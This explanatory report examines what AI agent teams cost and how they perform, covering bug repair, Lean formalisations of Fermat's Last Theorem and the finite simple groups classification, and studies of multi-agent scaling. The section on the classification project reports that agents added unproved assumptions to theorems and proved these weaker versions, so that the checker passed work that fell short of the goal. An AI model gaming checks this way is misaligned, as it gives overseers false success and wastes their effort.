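One explanation for why agents overtook the fixed procedure is that bug repair is uncertain, so a system that chooses its own steps has an advantage. The other is that AI companies trained their models for agent work and spread the cost over all their users.

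Uncertainty alone can't explain the timing, because the 500 bugs are the same ones SWE-agent failed on in 2024. Most of the later improvement must come from the models, since the same short agent program now scores anywhere from 7.8% to 97% depending on the model. Program design mattered more with older models. In *ReCreate* (2026), the best of five leading open-source agent programs running on GPT-4o solved 147 of the 300 Lite problems, about 50% more than Agentless did in 2024.

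Some of that improvement comes from training specifically for agent work. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) ran models trained on agent work in the same agent program as their base model, and the trained models did better. The task was to write a single method, a small unit of code, which leaves little to search for. The larger trained model scored 66.6 when it simply wrote an answer, 39.6 as an agent with ten steps and 63.5 with 75 steps. Even after training, letting the model choose its own steps wasted money on this task.

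Other training would help both a fixed procedure and an agent. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) trained a model on the separate steps of a fixed procedure, such as locating a bug and writing the repair, and found that these skills carried over to agent work. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports the same effect. An agent's higher score may therefore come partly from a model that is better at each step, rather than better at choosing the next step.

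A fair test would need two models of similar general ability, only one of them trained for agent work. Each would try to repair new bugs both in a fixed procedure and in an agent loop, with the same budget. The loop should help both models if choosing steps is valuable in itself, but only the trained model if the benefit depends on training. Researchers could then repeat the test after telling the models where each fault is. The loop's advantage should shrink or disappear if it comes from uncertainty about the fault's location, but remain if it comes from familiarity with agent programs.

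The evidence so far suggests that both explanations are partly right, in that uncertainty makes it useful to choose steps and training lets a model benefit from doing so. If that training cost $100 million and users ran ten billion tasks, it would add one cent to the cost of each task. A company that spent $100 million to repair 10,000 of its own bugs would pay $10,000 per bug.

Someone with an ordinary Python bug can use the agent without knowing which explanation is right. The answer matters for uncertain work that no developer has trained a model to do. If agents succeed mainly because of training, they may perform on such work as SWE-agent did in 2024, and a fixed procedure would again be worth trying first.

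## Formalising long proofs: when a team of agents pays

Nearly all the bugs in SWE-bench Verified would take a programmer at most four hours to fix, but formalising a long mathematical proof can take experts years. They have to rewrite the proof in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. They must also fill in the steps that mathematicians leave to their readers and formalise any earlier results the proof relies on, if nobody has done so yet. The task is still bounded, because once somebody has stated the theorem correctly in Lean, the computer can check whether the proof is complete.

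### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b, c and n satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is larger than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In September 2026 Anthropic released the first complete computer-checked version, which dozens of agents had written in 11 days. The agents ran on a general-purpose internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 and produced 13 million lines of Lean containing about 29,500 theorems.

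Several earlier attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped coordinating well. The project succeeded after Anthropic moved it to Prove2Me, a platform from the group of Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher who is also at Columbia University. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia laboratory involved, describes the platform's main idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. An agent can prove a statement directly, or split it into smaller statements and prove that they imply it. Other agents search the tree for statements that still need a proof. The platform keeps each statement and each proof in its own file, so many agents can work at once without editing the same text.

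People did very little of the mathematics. According to Anthropic's timeline of the run, *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. Peng sometimes set priorities, for instance by asking the agents to finish one of Barry Mazur's theorems soon.

Agents usually checked whether a statement was true before any of them tried to prove it, and caught several false ones this way. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma after arguing through a case that it should have calculated. Another agent did the calculation and found a counterexample before any agent had used the lemma.

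The agents were poor at estimating effort. They expected one step to take weeks, but it took two hours and 16 minutes, largely because an earlier proof already contained the hard part. One agent estimated that a different lemma would take a few days, but it turned out to depend on a theorem estimated to take months. Advance estimates would therefore have been of little use to anyone deciding whether to approve the project.

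Anthropic gave no dollar cost but reported about six billion output tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $40 per million output tokens for the next version of the model. At that price, the output would cost about $240,000. This estimate excludes the failed attempts, the staff and the input tokens, and agents read far more tokens than they write.

A smaller project suggests how much the missing input might add to the cost. Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026) reports that 16 agents spent two weeks and about $20,000 on a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. Nicholas Carlini, the Anthropic researcher who ran the experiment, put its output at 140 million tokens. At $25 per million, that output cost only $3,500. If output made up the same share of the Fermat project's total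 cost, the project would have cost about $1.4 million, or $47 per theorem. This is a guess based on one other project, but it is probably closer to the full cost than $240,000.

### A thousand agents

Anthropic later repeated the proof with a newer model and a much larger team. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that one lead agent and 999 helpers finished in 28.7 hours without Prove2Me or a researcher to steer them. The lead split up the work, and the helpers used an ordinary database to claim tasks, share notes and record results. The team used a third as many output tokens as the first team, which would cost about $80,000 at the same price, and its proof was a seventh as long.

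The second team had a newer model, started with 47 lemmas from the first proof, and received a list of 59 intermediate milestones that gave it part of a plan. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these advantages from the effect of team size, so it doesn't show that 1,000 agents are cheaper than a few dozen.

The larger team also needed more infrastructure, which token counts don't include. When the researchers ran 100 agents on one shared machine, they had to stop or restart more than half the runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. They then gave each agent its own small virtual machine and used a separate program to check each command before it ran.

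### The classification of finite simple groups

The second large project formalised a far longer proof. A group is a collection of transformations that can be combined and undone, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the basic pieces from which all finite groups are made, and the classification theorem lists them all. About 100 mathematicians proved it over several decades, in more than 500 articles totalling roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a complete Lean version in October 2026, after engineers and mathematicians had directed dozens of agents for 24 days.

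The most detailed account of the work is *数十agent,24天挑战数学界巨型工程,还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), by the Chinese technology publication 机器之心. On 1 October the company drew up a plan with 108 milestones and about 380 tasks, and the first agents began claiming tasks the next day. Some agents broke theorems into parts or searched for existing results, while others wrote proofs, reviewed statements or merged code. Mathematicians worked on the main obstacles, and engineers kept the system running.

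Early on, agents repeatedly added assumptions to theorems and proved these weaker versions instead of the ones the project needed. Lean accepted the proofs because the reasoning was valid, but nobody had proved the assumptions. Axiom Math had to delete tens of thousands of lines that relied on them.

As the code grew, agents began to write it faster than Lean could check it, because changing one basic theorem could force Lean to recheck everything that depended on it. The engineers therefore stored and shared results that Lean had already confirmed. Then, on 13 October, dozens of agents worked all day and completed only one stage of the proof. The remaining tasks were too large, and the agents could not tell which of their many small results brought them closer to the goal. The company divided the tasks further and made agents explain how the pieces would combine into the theorem they needed.

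The published proof also had errors. Most were small, but Axiom Math listed 34 departures from the literature as noteworthy. In a 1986 paper, John Walter had assumed that a certain operation on one family of groups always leads back to the same family. An agent found a counterexample. The company consulted two specialists, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, and the agents then proved a new theorem that avoided the gap. The company's mathematicians later found a shorter route that didn't need the new theorem, so some of this work was avoidable.

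People contributed more to this proof than to the Fermat proof. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) credits 31 contributors. If all 31 had worked on nothing else for 24 days, their time would come to about two person-years, or $300,000 at $150,000 a year.

No computing cost for the project appears to be public, and Axiom Math did not disclose which models it used. The length of the code is a poor guide to the cost. The Fermat project used about 460 output tokens per line. At that rate, the roughly 42 million lines that Axiom Math didn't take from an earlier project would have taken 19 billion tokens. But Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* records seven million tokens for a 652-line solution to one contest problem. At that rate, the same 42 million lines would have taken 450 billion.

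### What people would have cost

People were already working on formalising the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London held a five-year grant for this task. He leads a community project that started in 2024. At $150,000 per person-year, the agents' cost of $1.4 million would pay for about nine person-years, so the agents were cheaper if the human project would have needed more than that.

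It probably would have. 韩's *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (2026) reports that 15 people took six years to formalise the Feit–Thompson theorem, one early part of the classification of finite simple groups. Even if they spent only a fifth of their time on it, the work took 18 person-years, for a theorem whose original proof was 255 pages long.

Most of the Fermat proof, however, is machine-written code that Mathlib, Lean's main community library, would not yet accept. A human team would have written less code and probably made more of it reusable. The agents' bill also excludes the human work they built on, including Mathlib itself and 106 files adapted from Buzzard's project and one other.

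Another option was to leave the proof as it was, which would have cost nothing. Mathematicians already accepted Wiles's proof, and Buzzard thought they learned nothing about mathematics from the formalisation, though they learned a great deal about what formalisation can now do. Formalising the classification was more useful, because so few people could check all 15,000 pages and the work exposed a real gap. Whether either project was worth its cost depends on the value of a reliable check, which nobody has estimated.

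The reason to pay for proofs is clearer in software, where errors can cause direct losses. The best-known example is seL4, an operating system's core, or kernel, with about 8,700 lines of C. Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that proving it correct took about 20 person-years, or $3 million at the same rate of pay. Nine of those years went into tools and methods, a fixed cost that later projects can share, as they can with an agent. Klein and colleagues expected a similar proof for another kernel to take only six person-years.

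In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced machine-checkable proofs for 123 open-source software libraries, in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*. Claude wrote the proofs, in some cases after repairing bugs it had found. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification requires, while the new proofs cover narrower security properties. One new proof, for example, rules out memory errors in certain test programs for inputs up to a set size. Multiplying 123 by seL4's 20 person-years would therefore overstate the saving. But few of these libraries could have justified years of expert work, so most would probably have had no proof otherwise.

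### Why proofs suit a team

A long proof looks like it has to be formalised in order, since each theorem depends on earlier ones. A team at Tsinghua University formalised one theorem in the classification that had a network of 30,298 statements behind it, with 186,187 links between them. The longest chain of dependencies was 458 levels deep, according to 韩. If agents had to finish each level before starting the next, even an unlimited number of them would need 458 rounds.

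Lean removes most of this waiting. An agent can prove theorem B from theorem A before anyone has proved A, if the exact statement of A is fixed. Once all the statements are in place, agents can prove them in any order. On the last evening of the Fermat project, proving one remaining statement completed several major theorems, and then the whole proof, within seconds.

This works only if the statements are correct. If A is false, the proof of B is useless, and so is anything that depends on B. Lean will not report an error, because each step is valid on its own. A team therefore spends less time waiting but has to check statements in advance, which is why both projects had agents review them.

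Some work still has to happen in sequence. The Tsinghua team ran independent tasks in parallel but made one change at a time when a change could affect the whole project. This was 4.2 times as fast as doing everything in sequence. If 24% of a job must be done in sequence, any number of agents can make it at most 4.2 times as fast.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) found a similar division in other work. Agents cooperate efficiently when they treat one another as tools, with well-defined requests and results, but struggle when they must treat one another as long-lived equals. A Lean statement is an unusually precise request, and a computer can check the resulting proof.

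### The price of several agents

Few tasks come with such a checker. In *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025), Anthropic described a team of agents that searches the web and writes a report. A lead agent plans the research and starts several subagents, which search different parts of the subject at the same time and return their findings. The lead agent then either starts more searches or writes the report, and a final agent adds citations.

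A team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 for the subagents scored 90.2% higher than a single Opus 4 agent on Anthropic's own research test. One task was to find the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The team succeeded by dividing up the companies, while the single agent searched one at a time and failed.

Anthropic also found that a single agent typically used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a team about 15 times as many. The team therefore used nearly four times as many tokens as one agent, and its score was not quite twice as high. If all tokens cost the same and the score measures success, each success costs about twice as much with the team, though Sonnet's lower price would narrow the difference. The team could still be worth the money when an answer is valuable, or when the single agent can't find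 it at all.

Some of the benefit probably came from spending more rather than from using several agents. On BrowseComp, the test of finding obscure facts, the number of tokens explained 80% of the variation in performance. A single agent with four times its usual budget would have been a better comparison. Early versions of the system also wasted money, sometimes starting 50 subagents for a simple question, so Anthropic told the lead agent how much effort to put into different kinds of questions.

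Yubin Kim and colleagues at Google and MIT controlled token use more closely in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (December 2025). They compared a single agent with four kinds of team: agents working separately, agents under a coordinator, agents conferring as equals, and agents that had a coordinator but could also contact one another directly. They tested 180 combinations of team, model and task, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave all of them the same tools and similar token budgets.

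On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent. One agent could examine a company's revenue while others looked at its costs or its market, and the coordinator needed only their conclusions. If both spend the same amount, the team's cost per success is about 45% lower.

On Minecraft planning tasks, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. Making one object uses up materials and changes what the player can make next, so each agent needs to know exactly what the others have done. The agents used tokens to share this information, which left fewer for planning. At equal spending, a 39% drop multiplies the cost per success by about 1.6, and a 70% drop multiplies it by about 3.3.

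Teams also spread mistakes. Kim and colleagues estimated that agents working separately amplified errors 17.2 times compared with a single agent, and that a coordinator reduced this to 4.4 times by catching some errors before they reached the final answer. An agent that accepts another agent's wrong figure will usually do the rest of its work correctly but still get a wrong result. In the formalisation projects, Lean caught invalid steps, so most of the remaining risk was that a formal statement didn't match the original mathematics.

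Adding agents also tended to help little or do harm when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. A team has less to gain there, but coordinating it still takes work. The exact threshold may not apply to newer models, or to projects that last for days, which are much longer than the tasks in the experiment.

### How cost grows with length

Long tasks can be expensive even for one agent, because small error rates compound, as they did for Auto-GPT. The evaluator METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and a model's time horizon is the length at which it succeeds half the time. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suggested in 2025 that METR's results fit a simple rule, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task. With a time horizon of h hours, the chance of completing a task of t hours is then

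p(t) = 2^(−t/h).

If the agent costs r dollars for each hour of a person's work, and starts again from the beginning after every failure, the cost per success is

r·t / p(t) = r·t·2^(t/h).

Doubling the length of a task therefore more than doubles its cost. Dividing the task into pieces of s hours and checking each one before continuing makes the cost r·t·2^(s/h), which grows only in proportion to t. The table uses an invented agent that costs $10 per hour of human work and has a time horizon of eight hours. It also assumes that a person costs $75 an hour and that checking is free.

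| Length of task | Person | Agent that restarts after each failure | Agent with a check after every hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $75 | $11 | $11 |
| 8 hours | $600 | $160 | $87 |
| 40 hours | $3,000 | $12,800 | $436 |
| 80 hours | $6,000 | about $819,000 | $872 |

Without intermediate checks, the agent becomes more expensive than the person once a task reaches about 23 hours, but with them it remains far cheaper at any length. This is probably the main reason it was affordable to have agents formalise proofs that would take people years. Lean divides the project into thousands of short tasks and checks each one at almost no cost. If a person had to spend an hour specifying and checking every piece, that alone would cost as much as doing the whole task by hand.

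The rule is only approximate, because an agent that notices its own mistakes can recover without starting again, while one that misunderstands the task may fail every time. The table also holds only if somebody already knows how to divide the work. On 13 October, Axiom Math's agents had a free checker and still made almost no progress, because their tasks were too large.

The hourly cost may also rise with the length of the task. In its 2025 study of time horizons, METR found that more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a person would have charged. Ord later used METR's data to examine the longest tasks that different models could do, and found signs that their hourly cost was rising and that for some models it was close to a person's pay. An agent can therefore be very cheap on typical tasks but poor value at the limit of its ability. But prices are also falling,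 so work at the limit of one model's ability may be routine for a cheaper model a year later.

### An existing model and a new team

For the Fermat proof, Anthropic built its team of agents from an existing model and did not train one for the theorem. The second run used mostly standard parts: a command line, a file editor, a shared code repository and a database. Axiom Math's project ran on AxiomProver, which had solved all 12 problems of the Putnam mathematics competition in December 2025, four of them after the contest ended. Axiom Math has not disclosed the models behind AxiomProver. Some may have special training in mathematics, but nothing suggests that the company trained one for this theorem.

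Such a team can go on to other work. Nine days after the classification, Axiom Math's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* announced a formal version of a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry. Smaller projects may not need a company's budget. In one Anthropic experiment, agents running on three personal subscriptions took three days to formalise the theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

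Training a model on the scale of Grok 4 just to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem would have added about $490 million to the cost. The same money would pay for nearly 3,300 person-years of work by human experts.
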